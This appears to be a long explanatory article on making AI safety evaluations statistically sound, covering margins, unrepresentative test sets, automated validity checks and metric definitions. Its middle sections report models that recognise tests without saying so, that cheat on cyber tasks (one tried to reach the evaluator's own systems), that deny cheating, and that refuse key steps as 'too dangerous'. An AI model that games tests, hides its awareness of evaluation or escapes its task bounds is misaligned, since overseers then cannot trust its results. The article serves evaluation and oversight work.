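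A team needs enough data for a safe model to pass a non-inferiority test. If both versions have a true rate of 2%, the team needs about 600 requests per version for an 80% chance of passing with a 2-point margin, and about 2,400 with a 1-point margin. Collecting less data makes the test harder to pass, so the team has a reason to run a proper evaluation.

An equivalence test applies the same idea in both directions. It consists of two one-sided tests, one to rule out an increase as large as the margin and one to rule out a decrease that large. The team concludes that two versions are equivalent if the 90% interval lies entirely between the two limits. The test suits questions such as whether a new scaffold leaves the safety score unchanged.

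A difference can be statistically significant and still small enough to count as equivalent. In Gringras's scaffold study, the drop under ReAct was significant (p = 0.017), but its confidence interval lay within his equivalence margin of 2 points. Equivalence on average didn't guarantee equivalence on each benchmark, and only four of the 12 combinations of scaffold and benchmark passed the equivalence test.

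### Choosing the margin

A team that sets the margin after seeing the interval can always pass, so it must set the margin first. *SafeStart* (2026) does this in testing a way to limit the damage when large models save computation by using fewer of their internal components, which can weaken their refusals. The researchers wrote down their rule on October 28, 2026, before generating any response on the test set. Their method would count as non-inferior to the original model if the upper limit of the 90% interval for the change in harmful answers was below 3 points. They also recorded a digital fingerprint of the analysis code.

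No formula gives the right margin. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) requires drug makers to justify theirs on both clinical and statistical grounds and says that no rule can cover every situation. The agency took comments until May 2026 on a draft replacement for this guidance, *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a guide for engineers, advises basing the margin on something concrete, such as a service agreement or a known level of noise, rather than picking a round number. Gringras chose 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy.

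For a chatbot, the concrete quantity could be the number of extra harmful answers. At the 100,000 harmful requests a month assumed earlier, a margin of 2 points allows up to 2,000 extra harmful answers a month, and someone responsible for the product should have to agree to that number. The baseline rate matters too. A 2-point margin may be tolerable when the old version's rate is 20%, but when it is 0.5%, the same margin would let the rate rise to 2.5%, five times what it was.

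Small losses can also add up. If each new version is allowed to be up to 2 points worse than the last, the fifth could be 10 points worse than the original. Comparing every version with the same early model, rerun under the current configuration, prevents this.

A team that can't agree on a margin can report the smallest one its data would satisfy, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in an experiment on what models can report about themselves. For the two chatbots above, that margin is 3.4 points. Readers can decide whether that is small enough, but a release gate still needs a fixed margin.

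### Requests unlike those in real use

Larger samples narrow all these intervals, but the intervals still apply only to the kind of request in the test. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of the harmful requests a chatbot receives are of a type it always refuses, and 5% are of a newer type that it answers 40% of the time. Its true harm rate is 2%. If the test contains only the first type, even a million requests will produce no harmful answers, and the upper bound on the harm rate will be close to zero.

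Kaur compared the wording of two popular benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On a scale where 1 means near-identical text, benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to each other and less than 0.06 to the real queries.

That gap is a weaker criticism of the benchmarks than it seems, because most people don't ask chatbots for harmful things, so a test of harmful requests ought to differ from ordinary traffic. The benchmarks might still resemble what real attackers write. Nobody can check this at scale, because there appears to be no large public collection of real attacks. Kaur thinks building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks. A company with its own users can also replay conversations from its live product, which measures misbehaviour more accurately, according to work highlighted in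 the July 2026 research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier*.

### Weak attempts to draw out a behaviour

A result may also be clean because the testers didn't try hard enough. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound. A model that completes a task has the ability, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better scaffold or more training, as happened with the software flaws described earlier. For misuse, they accept that testers need to find only what an attacker could get the model to do, not everything it could do. Testers can manage that if the attackers are amateurs, less easily if they are a state, and hardly at all if they have the model's weights and the same tools as the testers.

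Skilled human testers can provide far stronger evidence than a fixed list, and Kaur's likelihood ratio shows when. Let q₁ be the chance that a testing campaign draws out the harm if the model is unsafe, and q₀ the chance if it is acceptable. A campaign that fails to draw out the harm has a likelihood ratio of (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). With invented values of q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, the ratio is 1/9. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean replies to match that if the harm rate is 0.1% for an unsafe model and 0.05% for an acceptable one. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the ratio is only 2/3, which is weak evidence. Interpreting a failed campaign therefore requires the testers' success rate against acceptable models as well as unsafe ones.

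Estimating q₁ requires a positive control, a model known to have the harmful behaviour. If the testers can't elicit the behaviour from that model, their failure to elicit it from the new one is little evidence that the new one lacks it. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests catch them. She also warns against counting each prompt as a trial, because an expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each in response to the last, has run only one.

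### Models that recognise a test

The calculation with a positive control is unreliable if the new model behaves well because it recognises the test. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a chatbot recognises 80% of test requests and never answers those harmfully, but answers 2% of the others harmfully. Its measured rate of harmful answers will be 0.4%. A test with fifty thousand requests would estimate that 0.4% precisely, but the rate in use could still be 2%.

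Models are good at telling tests from real use when someone asks them to. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts from evaluations and from ordinary use, and asked questions such as whether the interaction seemed natural. Each model's score was the chance that it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. Li and colleagues correct for the part of the score that depends on which model wrote the transcripts. However, they measured only whether models can spot a test when asked, and a model that can do so may not think about it otherwise.

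Asking a model whether it suspected a test, or searching its written reasoning for suspicions, is an unreliable way to check whether it recognized the evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, according to O'Brien in *Evaluation Awareness*. The figures for its predecessor were 72% and 11%.

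Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to look for signs that a model recognizes a test without saying so. One copy of a model translates the internal state of the model under test into text, and another copy tries to reconstruct the state from the text. Training rewards accurate reconstruction. In a test of whether Claude takes destructive actions while writing code, 16% of the translations showed signs of test recognition, although Claude never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% for a popular coding benchmark and below 1% for real conversations. The translations sometimes contain invented details, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods.

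Whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is less clear. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed. It cites one study in which stated awareness had little effect on open-weight models, and two others in which awareness caused more refusals or fewer covert actions. In a comparison cited by *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1% depending on whether they seemed to be under observation.

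A correlation between suspecting a test and behaving safely doesn't show that the suspicion caused the behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) gave models hazardous tasks in chat and in simulated robot control. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes where its reasoning suggested it suspected a test, and in 39% of the others. The suspicion may have made it careful, or the most blatantly dangerous tasks may have both looked like tests and been easier to refuse. Recognising a test also doesn't always make a model behave better. In one episode the model reasoned that the right answer might be to refuse, then added, "But the eval probably wants the pour done", and poured.

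Experiments that change a model's belief about whether it is being tested are more convincing. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values bias their answers. When a note said the prompt was part of an evaluation, the bias fell greatly for almost all models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts that Anthropic did roughly the reverse with Claude Sonnet 4.5, altering its internal state to suppress talk of being tested, and that in some cases this made it more likely to misbehave. A safety platform can easily copy the first experiment by running part of a test with and without such a note. If the harm rate falls when the note is present, the model's belief about testing affects its behaviour. If the rate doesn't change, that is weaker reassurance, since the model may have recognised the test both times.

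### Models that cheat

A model can also invalidate a test by reaching the goal in a way the testers didn't intend. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by AISI in July 2026, describes this problem. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden string in a simulated system while following rules. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope or breaks a rule, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone. Another language model read the full record of each attempt and flagged violations.

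All five models in the analysis tried to cheat at least some of the time, and GPT-5.4's rate was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less, which AISI takes as a sign that the details of training matter. In one case, a configuration mistake made a task impossible, and the model tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems from outside. The attempt set off a security alert and failed.

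Models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating. AISI therefore reads transcripts by hand before publishing a result, and says that to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated its published figures. That statement is itself a clean result, and its value depends on how much cheating the reviewers and the automated monitor can catch. Because these checks can miss cheating, AISI describes its measured rates of cheating as lower bounds.

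Searches for cheating can find very different amounts of it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports an audit by the security company Dreadnode of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Cheating played a part in 37.1% of the successful attempts, and excluding those attempts lowers the average success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. An earlier audit by NIST found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from one benchmark, although that is a share of all logs rather than of successes. In the Dreadnode audit, the strictest instructions not to cheat reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but in some cases a warning increased cheating in four of the models.

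In a test of dangerous abilities, undetected cheating makes a model look more capable than it is, which leads to a false alarm. In a test of safe behaviour, it can lead to false reassurance. For example, if the score depends on a log the model can edit, the model can get a clean result by editing the log. Running more tasks won't reveal this, but reading a sample of the transcripts behind the clean results might.

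### Whether company reports support their claims

Companies publish evaluation reports to justify releasing their models, so they face all of these problems in public. In the best-known criticism, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually didn't explain why their results implied safety. For instance, OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and scored so well on the fourth that OpenAI called that test nearly saturated. OpenAI still concluded that the model fell short of its threshold for high risk, without stating which results would have led it to a different conclusion.

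Stein-Perlman also thought the companies' testing was too weak. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from a model that had scored 0.51 when METR tested it. Google DeepMind raised a score from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts. He admits that he picked these examples because they were bad, since there was too little public information for a systematic analysis.

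No company replied in the discussion below his post, though Anthropic had noted in its report that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. One reader partly defended the companies, arguing that high thresholds are reasonable because existing tests don't require long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model can do well on them and still be of little practical use to an attacker. He may be right, but the companies could have made this argument themselves. He also agreed that Anthropic should explain its reasoning.

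*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that most companies reported results from either before or after adding safeguards, but not both. A clean result from a model with safeguards doesn't show what happens when someone gets around them, and a low score from a model without them doesn't show that they would hold in a more capable successor.

Newer reports disclose more, at least about test recognition. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), the report on Claude Opus 4.7 says the model voiced awareness of being tested in roughly 9% of transcripts from one alignment test. In a 2026 document, Anthropic disclosed that an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the test, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) notes. But admitting a weakness doesn't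 explain why the remaining evidence is sufficient, and cheema complained that Anthropic hardly estimated the effect of the Mythos 5.2 figures.

The basic numbers were often missing as well. Kaur reviewed nine company documents published between 2023 and 2025 and found only one harm rate with both an exact count of harmful outputs and an exact total. None of the documents reported how closely the test items were related. Her review doesn't cover documents from 2026, which may do better. A company could fix this with almost no effort by replacing "no harmful outputs observed" with "0 of 520 requests, 95% upper bound 0.57% if independent" and adding how many distinct scenarios the requests came from.

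Outside testers could check such claims, but their work has become harder. Some told Axios that they now get days rather than weeks with a model before its release, often through a single rate-limited connection shared with other testers. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (July 2026) that companies grant this access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them.

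## Automated checks that a result is valid before anyone sees it

Teams rarely look for faults after a good score, so a platform should run the same checks on every result and show the score only if the result passes. A/B testing platforms have done this for years. Their best-known check is for a sample ratio mismatch, which is a split of users between versions that differs from the planned split by more than chance would plausibly explain.

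### Counting users before comparing them

Suppose a shop plans to divide its visitors equally between two pages, and its data contain 1,000 visitors. The chi-square test measures how far the counts are from the plan. For each page, it takes the difference between the observed count O and the expected count E, squares it and divides by E. The test statistic is the sum:

χ² = Σ (O − E)²/E.

*Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide on Lukas Vermeer's website about sample ratio mismatch, works through two cases. A split of 502 to 498 gives a p-value of 0.90, so there is no sign of a fault. A split of 600 to 400 gives a χ² of 40 and a p-value below one in a billion. The check needs the visitor counts as well as the percentages, because ten visitors split six to four would give a p-value of 0.53.

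Every A/B test at Microsoft must pass a check for sample ratio mismatch before the platform reveals its results, according to *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing*. A test fails if the p-value is below 0.0005. At this threshold, 10,000 tests with no real mismatch would produce about five false alarms, compared with 500 at the usual 0.05. With a million users and an intended even split, the check still flags a split of 50.2% to 49.8%.

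Such a small imbalance matters because the missing users are rarely a random sample. The news site MSN once tested an image carousel with 16 cards instead of 12. The team expected more engagement, but the results showed a significant drop, and the 16-card version had fewer users than planned. *Taxonomy Of Causes*, from the same website, explains that the platform removed suspected bots from the data, and that its filter treated an unusually large number of distinct actions as a sign of a bot. The longer carousel had made some people so active that the filter removed them. After the team adjusted the filter, the mismatch disappeared and the results showed a large increase in engagement.

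Missing users can also make a bad change look harmless. In a real test described in *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2.48% of 9,463 visitors converted on the old page and 2.51% of 7,681 on the new one. The new page took about five seconds longer to load, which had affected the tracking. If the roughly 1,800 missing visitors had left without converting, the new page's true rate was 2.04%, or 18% worse than the old one.

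Microsoft found a mismatch in about 6% of its A/B tests. LinkedIn reported one in about 10% of its triggered tests, which analyse only users who met some condition, such as visiting the checkout page. Both companies had already spent several years fixing the causes, so the problem may well be more common elsewhere.

To find the cause of a mismatch, Microsoft's investigators usually start by repeating the check for each segment of users, such as those with a particular browser. If only one segment fails, the cause is probably specific to it. For a triggered test, which includes only users who met some condition, they also check the full set of users. If that passes, the condition is probably at fault. For example, the condition might be seeing a new coupon field that exists in only one of the versions.

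The investigators also work out at which stage users went missing. A bug in assignment once gave one version 499 of a thousand groups of users instead of 500, which did little harm. While the test is running, a version may crash or load too slowly for its users to be recorded. The MSN fault arose later, during log processing, and the coupon mistake would arise in the final analysis.

### Checking the system itself

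An A/A test compares two identical versions, so any consistent difference between them must come from the system. Microsoft's *Data Quality* recommends it as an end-to-end test, which should show a balanced split and no significant changes. Some metrics will still differ by chance, so it helps to look at many comparisons together. Out of 200 independent comparisons, about ten should be significant at the 5% level, and 20 or more would strongly suggest a fault. An A/A test would have exposed the badly assigned groups of users but not the MSN fault, which arose only because the two carousels were different.

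Platforms that repeat their checks while a test is running get more false alarms, for the same reason teams do when they keep checking their results. *Ensure A/B Test Quality at Scale with Automated Randomization Validation* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports that eBay's first monitor "generated tons of noisy signals". In tests with millions of users, the monitor flagged deviations as small as 0.1%, which eBay considers normal.

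The replacement is a sequential test with a tolerance of one percentage point for an even split. It raises an alarm when the data are 20 times as probable under a deviation of that size as under the planned split. On daily data from 519 experiments, a chi-square test at the 1% level gave 719 false alarms and the new method gave 16, while correct alarms fell only from 285 to 282. Both methods missed about half of the supposed mismatches. But eBay had labelled any gap above 1% as a mismatch, even in small tests where chance can easily produce one, so all these figures measure agreement with a rule of thumb rather than with confirmed faults.

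Automated checks can find some faults before an experiment begins. *PlanAlyzer* (Tosch, Bakshy and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that examines experiments written in PlanOut, a language developed at Facebook. Suppose a script randomly gives each user one of two video qualities, then makes a second random choice between two settings, but bases it on the video quality instead of the user's ID. PlanOut calculates its "random" choices from whatever identifier the script supplies, so everyone with the same video quality gets the same setting, and two of the four combinations never occur. The tool detects this fault, as well as versions that no user can receive and assignments that depend on something the script doesn't record.

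Tosch and colleagues tested the tool by inserting faults into 50 real scripts. It found 92% of the faults, and 92% of its warnings were right. It did less well on 566 scripts that Facebook had already reviewed and used. It warned of unrecorded influences in 111 of them, but 47 of these warnings were plainly false, and the others concerned leftover testing code or assignments that may have been random. The tool also can't predict which users will go missing after launch.

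A safety platform could run similar checks before spending money on a run. It could confirm that the judge isn't the model under test, that both models have the same time and length limits, that no request appears twice by mistake, and that every tool responds to a trial call.

### Missing replies in a safety evaluation

A safety evaluation usually sends every prompt to both models, so it has no random split to check. But replies can still go missing, as users can in a randomized experiment.

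Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform sends 1,000 prompts to each of two models. It ends up with 990 scored replies from model A and 940 from model B. An engineer who copied the check from A/B testing would compare these totals with an even split of 965 each:

χ² = 25²/965 + 25²/965 ≈ 1.3.

The p-value is about 0.26, so the check finds nothing. It allows for the chance variation of a random split, but here the platform scheduled exactly 1,000 items for each model. The engineer should compare missing items with scheduled ones. Model A is missing 10 replies and model B is missing 60. If both were equally likely to lose a reply, each would be missing about 35 and have 965 scored:

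χ² = 25²/35 + 25²/35 + 25²/965 + 25²/965 ≈ 37.

The p-value is now about one in a billion, so the two models almost certainly didn't lose replies at the same rate.

The judge marks 20 of model A's replies and 15 of model B's as harmful. On a dashboard, model B looks safer, at 1.6% against 2.0%. But if all 60 of model B's missing replies were harmful, its true count would be 75, or 7.5%, while model A's can't exceed 30. Even if only six of model B's missing replies were harmful, the ranking would reverse if model A's were all harmless.

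*Frequently Asked Questions* describes the same calculation for A/B tests under the name "extreme value bounds". It warns that the bounds are often too wide to be useful, and an A/B tester also has to guess how many users are missing. A safety platform knows the exact number and can often recover the replies. It can also apply its gate to the upper bound. With a limit of 5%, model A would pass at 3.0%, and model B would have to wait until the team had recovered enough replies. (These bounds leave out sampling error, which the gate should add.)

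To find the cause, the team can sort the 60 missing items by type of harm and by the stage where they disappeared. If most were long replies to requests about weapons, for instance, a time limit may have cut off the most detailed and therefore most harmful answers.

Published evaluations do have uneven gaps like this. *RSIBench-Infra* (2026) tests whether AI agents can speed up the software that trains and runs other models. Claude Opus 5.5 has scores on only 10 of the 20 tasks, because on the others its provider's service stopped the work with a message about a possible breach of safety policy. The paper explains that all of the model's averages cover only those 10 tasks. A fair comparison with another agent would use only the tasks that both completed. According to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, OpenAI ran its models o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of the 500 problems in the coding test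 SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure problems. Depending on the results for the 23 missing problems, each model's score on the full set could fall anywhere within a range of 4.6 percentage points.

### Six checks for a safety run

The table lists checks a platform could run before showing a score. The thresholds are suggestions, and each company would have to adjust them to its own data.

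| Check | Input | Test | Withhold the score if | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Scheduled and scored items for each model | Chi-square on missing items | p < 0.0005, or over 1% missing | Find the cause and recover the replies |
| Unparsed answers | Replies or verdicts that the software can't read | Chi-square between models | p < 0.0005, or over 1% unreadable | Have people score them |
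| Tool and network errors | Error codes in the logs | Chi-square between models | p < 0.0005, or errors in over 2% of items | Repair the fault and rerun those items for both models |
| Identical reruns | Two runs of the baseline model | Request-by-request comparison | p < 0.0005, or identical wording at a temperature above 0 | Look for stored replies, overload or a changed model |
| Judge accuracy | 80 harmful and 300 harmless replies with known scores | Count of verdicts | Under 64 harmful replies caught, or over 6 harmless ones flagged | Suspend the judge and rescore |
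| Known-unsafe model | 100 requests to a model with a 20% harm rate | Count of replies marked harmful | Under 10 | Hold every pass since the last successful check |

The fixed limits are needed because the chi-square test only compares the models with each other, so it would find no difference if both lost 30% of their replies. Microsoft's threshold is also rather strict for samples this small. With 10 replies missing from model A, model B could lose 32, more than twice the number of harmful replies the judge found, before the p-value fell below 0.0005.

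When a provider's filter blocks a reply, the platform should count it as a refusal if customers will have the same filter. Otherwise, the platform should treat the item as missing, because the test hasn't shown what the model would have done without the filter.

The identical reruns work like an A/A test, and some variation between them is normal. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified problems and found that the success rate of the same model and scaffold varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. The check in the table therefore withholds a score only when the changes between reruns are very lopsided. If 20 requests got different verdicts in the two runs, at least 18 would have to change in the same direction. A smaller gap between the reruns should still appear beside the result, because a team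 shouldn't make much of a 2-point difference between models if two runs of the same model differ by 3 points.

The judge check uses the same kind of anchor set as an audit after a version change, but the platform runs it every time. A judge that catches 90% of harmful replies would fail the check by chance about 0.2% of the time.

### A model that must fail

A known-unsafe model is a positive control for the whole process, from the scaffold to the gate. If that model passes, something in the evaluation is broken.

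Researchers call models that they train to misbehave "model organisms". *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) compares them to mice that are given diseases so that medical researchers can test treatments on them. It adds that outsiders could build them to audit a company's methods.

The model in the table has a harm rate of 20%, so it should give about 20 harmful replies to 100 requests. A working evaluation would find fewer than ten only about 0.2% of the time. If a fault hid three-quarters of the harmful replies, the check would detect it 97% of the time. If the fault hid half of them, the check would detect it only 45% of the time, so a team that wants to detect smaller faults needs more requests.

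The choice of control model also matters. Even a very poor judge would fail a model that answers every request with detailed instructions for a bomb, so the control model's harmful replies should be as varied and as hard to recognise as those the team expects from a real model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a good model organism should show the target behaviour reliably, stay about as capable as the original model, and produce natural-looking output. The paper is about models for interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, but the criteria suit a control model too.

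A control model can't expose a fault that affects only the new model. For example, the control might fail as expected while a time limit cuts off the new model's longest answers. And if the control misbehaves openly, its failure doesn't show that the evaluation would catch a model that behaves well only because it recognises the test.

The team can also add a simple program that refuses every request. Its harm rate should be zero, so any other score means the judge is treating refusals as harmful.

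### Noise from computing infrastructure

The size of the computer an agent works on affects its score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Anthropic noticed that its scores didn't match the official ones and that up to 6% of tasks were failing because of system errors. Its system was stopping tasks that exceeded their recommended memory, even for a moment.

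The company then ran the same Claude model under six settings, from strict limits to none. The share of tasks with infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

The score did not rise in step with the fall in errors, though. Tripling the allowance cut errors to 2.1% but barely affected the score, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, errors fell by only 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4, because the extra memory let the agent install large software packages and use methods that the tighter limits had ruled out. Counting errors would miss much of this effect, so the platform also has to record each run's computing resources and keep them the same for both models.

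The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of score gaps below 3 points between agents unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

These were tests of ordinary programming, but the same thing could happen in a test of whether an agent can carry out a cyberattack. A small computer would then make the agent look less dangerous than it is, because an attacker can rent a bigger one.

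Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that its maintainers have since repaired 28 tasks in version 2.1, and that agents then solved some that none had solved before. For version 4.0, they used Anthropic's method to set the time, memory and processing power for each task. According to Terminal-Bench, most of the remaining errors are refusals and replies that exceed the length limit.

### Faults that only transcripts reveal

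A run can have no missing replies, no error codes and a working judge, and still have a fault that people notice only by reading what the agent did.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at 71 hacking tasks by agents based on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, and another set off its provider's policy detector in 30%. Two agents were instructed to call a tool in every turn but did so in fewer than half. Any of these problems can lower a score even if the model is able to do the task.

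In a test of dangerous abilities, a low score is good news for a company that wants to release the model, so perhaps nobody will look into it. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking tasks. Its transcripts showed that it sometimes refused key steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for typical phrases found only a few of the refusals, because models word them in many ways. The researchers might never have read the transcripts if they had expected a low score, which is a good reason to read a random sample after every run.

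Dubois and colleagues also mention AgentHarm, a test of whether agents help with harmful tasks. Its error messages included the folder name "benchmark", which revealed to the model that it was being evaluated. Researchers discovered this only later.

Faults can affect a large part of a test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, where an agent handles requests from simulated airline customers. Nine tasks had expected answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Across 13 models, agents solved an average of 20.8% of tasks on all five attempts, and 40.0% when the faulty tasks were excluded.

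Some of that increase was inevitable because Kirgis and colleagues began their search with tasks that almost no agent solved, and removing hard tasks raises the average whether or not they are faulty. But they checked every suspected fault by hand, so removing the tasks was probably justified.

Other faults make a score too high. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that an agent that came with an official version of τ-Bench had test questions among its worked examples. The researchers discovered this only after they had finished evaluating the agent.

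### How well automated readers work

Nobody can read thousands of novel-length transcripts, so researchers have begun to use language models to scan them. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built scanners for four kinds of fault: answers the agent can look up, broken tools, unclear answer formats and tasks the agent can solve by guessing. Too few real transcripts contained clear faults, so the team planted faults to develop the scanners, then tested them on other transcripts without planted faults.

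The scanners found confirmed problems in five widely used benchmarks. In one task, an agent was supposed to run three programs and report the labels on the resulting graph, but it read the labels in the code instead. Another task in the same benchmark marked "light blue" as wrong because the expected answer was "blue".

Performance varied a lot between scanners. The guessing scanner with GPT-5.4 caught 93% of the faults that people had confirmed, but the broken-tool scanner with Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught only 17%. With GPT-5.4, the broken-tool scanner caught 74%, but the published figures imply that only about one in six of its warnings was right. Commands often fail during normal tasks, and the scanner sometimes flagged these failures as real faults. The confidence intervals are wide, and the human readers may have missed some faults.

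Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts someone has to check without finding a fault before ruling out a fault rate of 5% or more. The calculation is the same as for a clean safety result, except that readers miss some faults. If people catch 80% of faults, a transcript has a 4% chance of containing one that they notice, so they need about

ln 0.05 / ln 0.96 ≈ 73

transcripts, which Mohl and colleagues round up to 75. A scanner that catches half needs about 120. That is a manageable amount of work for a release decision, although it assumes that the transcripts are independent.

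### Alarms that people learn to ignore

Six independent checks, each at the 5% significance level, would stop about 26% of healthy runs by chance. Most warnings would be false, and teams would soon assume that all of them were. With the thresholds in the table, fewer than 1% of healthy runs would be stopped by chance. If 6% of runs had a real fault, as in Microsoft's A/B tests, and the checks caught most of those faults, the great majority of warnings would be real.

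It is better to use the scanners' warnings to choose which transcripts people read, and to withhold a score only when a person confirms a fault that could affect it. Blocking a result after every warning would work much worse. The scanners flagged almost every transcript from one cybersecurity benchmark, probably because its tasks involve looking for information the agent isn't supposed to have.

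Even accurate warnings may have little effect if the score stays visible beside them. The company Vista added automatic mismatch checks to A/B testing software bought from other firms. Every day, the system emails the owner of any experiment that fails a check. Vermeer, Anderson and Acebal report that one of the first alerts went to a team that hadn't known about such checks but quickly traced the mismatch to a slow page on mobile devices. But Vista can't stop the outside software from showing results, and Vermeer and colleagues worry that people will ignore the warnings and draw invalid conclusions.

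Microsoft avoids this by withholding results, and there is more reason to do so for safety tests. A team that has already seen a 1.6% harm rate will be tempted to explain away 60 missing replies. If it sees only that 60 replies are missing, it has no reason to prefer one explanation over another. Occasionally the company will urgently need an answer despite a failed check, and the platform can then show the worst-case figure, which is 7.5% for model B.

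People may also trust a green tick too much. A pass shows only that the six checks detected none of the faults they are designed to detect. The platform should therefore list the checks it ran and their results instead of labelling a run "valid".

### Runs that work perfectly and measure the wrong thing

Gringras's original sycophancy test consisted of factual questions by mistake, but it could easily have passed the first five checks. All the replies could have arrived, and the scores could have been accurate and repeatable.

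Testing the known-unsafe model might have revealed the mistake. A model trained to agree with whatever opinion a user expresses would probably have answered the factual questions normally, because they contained no opinion to agree with. Seeing a sycophantic model pass a sycophancy test would have prompted someone to read the questions. This check only works if the known-unsafe model has the behaviour that the company is worried about. If the team had trained it with the same mistaken questions, the check would have missed the mistake.

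A test can also measure something real that isn't what the company needs to know. On τ-Bench Airline, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores. Kirgis and colleagues examined 13 tasks in which the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's rules. GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance by granting a refund the policy didn't allow. The overall score combined this weakness with everything else the agents did, and checks for missing replies or network errors would not have revealed it.

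## Who defines the safety metrics

A run can pass every automated check and still produce a number that another team would have calculated differently. Common examples are the refusal rate and the attack success rate, because teams can disagree about what to count in the numerator and the denominator.

### One hundred replies, three refusal rates

Suppose a platform sends 100 harmful requests to a chatbot, and three teams calculate the refusal rate from the same outcomes.

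| Outcome | Number | Safety team | Model team | Product team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusal | 60 | Refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| Refusal followed by partial help | 12 | Not a refusal | Refusal | Refusal |
| Full help | 8 | Not a refusal | Not a refusal | Not a refusal |
| Harmless reply to a misunderstood request | 10 | Not a refusal | Not a refusal | Left out |
| Block by a separate filter | 6 | Not a refusal | Left out | Refusal |
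| Timeout | 4 | Not a refusal | Left out | Left out |
| Refusal rate | | 60/100 = 60% | 72/90 = 80% | 78/86 = 91% |

The safety team wants to know how often the model demonstrably refused, so it counts only plain refusals and divides by all the requests it sent. The model team wants to measure only the model, so it leaves out the ten requests the model never replied to. The product team wants to describe what customers experience, so it counts a block by the filter as a refusal. It also leaves out requests the model misunderstood, arguing that they didn't test anything.

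All three definitions are defensible, but only the product team's result would pass a gate that requires 85%. The attack success rate depends just as much on how it is defined. It is 8% if the team counts only full help and divides by all 100 requests, but 25% if the team also counts partial help and divides by the 80 replies in which the model either refused or helped.

Suppose a second chatbot gives 50 plain refusals, 20 refusals with partial help and 10 full answers, and the other outcomes stay the same. It is more harmful than the first and scores lower under every definition. But if the product team tests it, they will report a rate of 88%. An executive who compares that with the safety team's 60% for the first chatbot will pick the more harmful one.

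### Writing a definition once

Airbnb had this problem with its business figures. Xie and Mao (2022) recall in *Democratizing Metrics at Airbnb* that by 2015 different teams were reporting different numbers. When someone fixed a mistake, the fix didn't reach the tables that others had built from the same data, and decision-makers began to lose trust. The company then built Minerva, in which a team defines a metric once and every dashboard, experiment and report uses that definition. Minerva tracked over 12,000 metrics when dbt Labs interviewed its product manager for *Robert Chang on Scaling Metrics @ Airbnb*.

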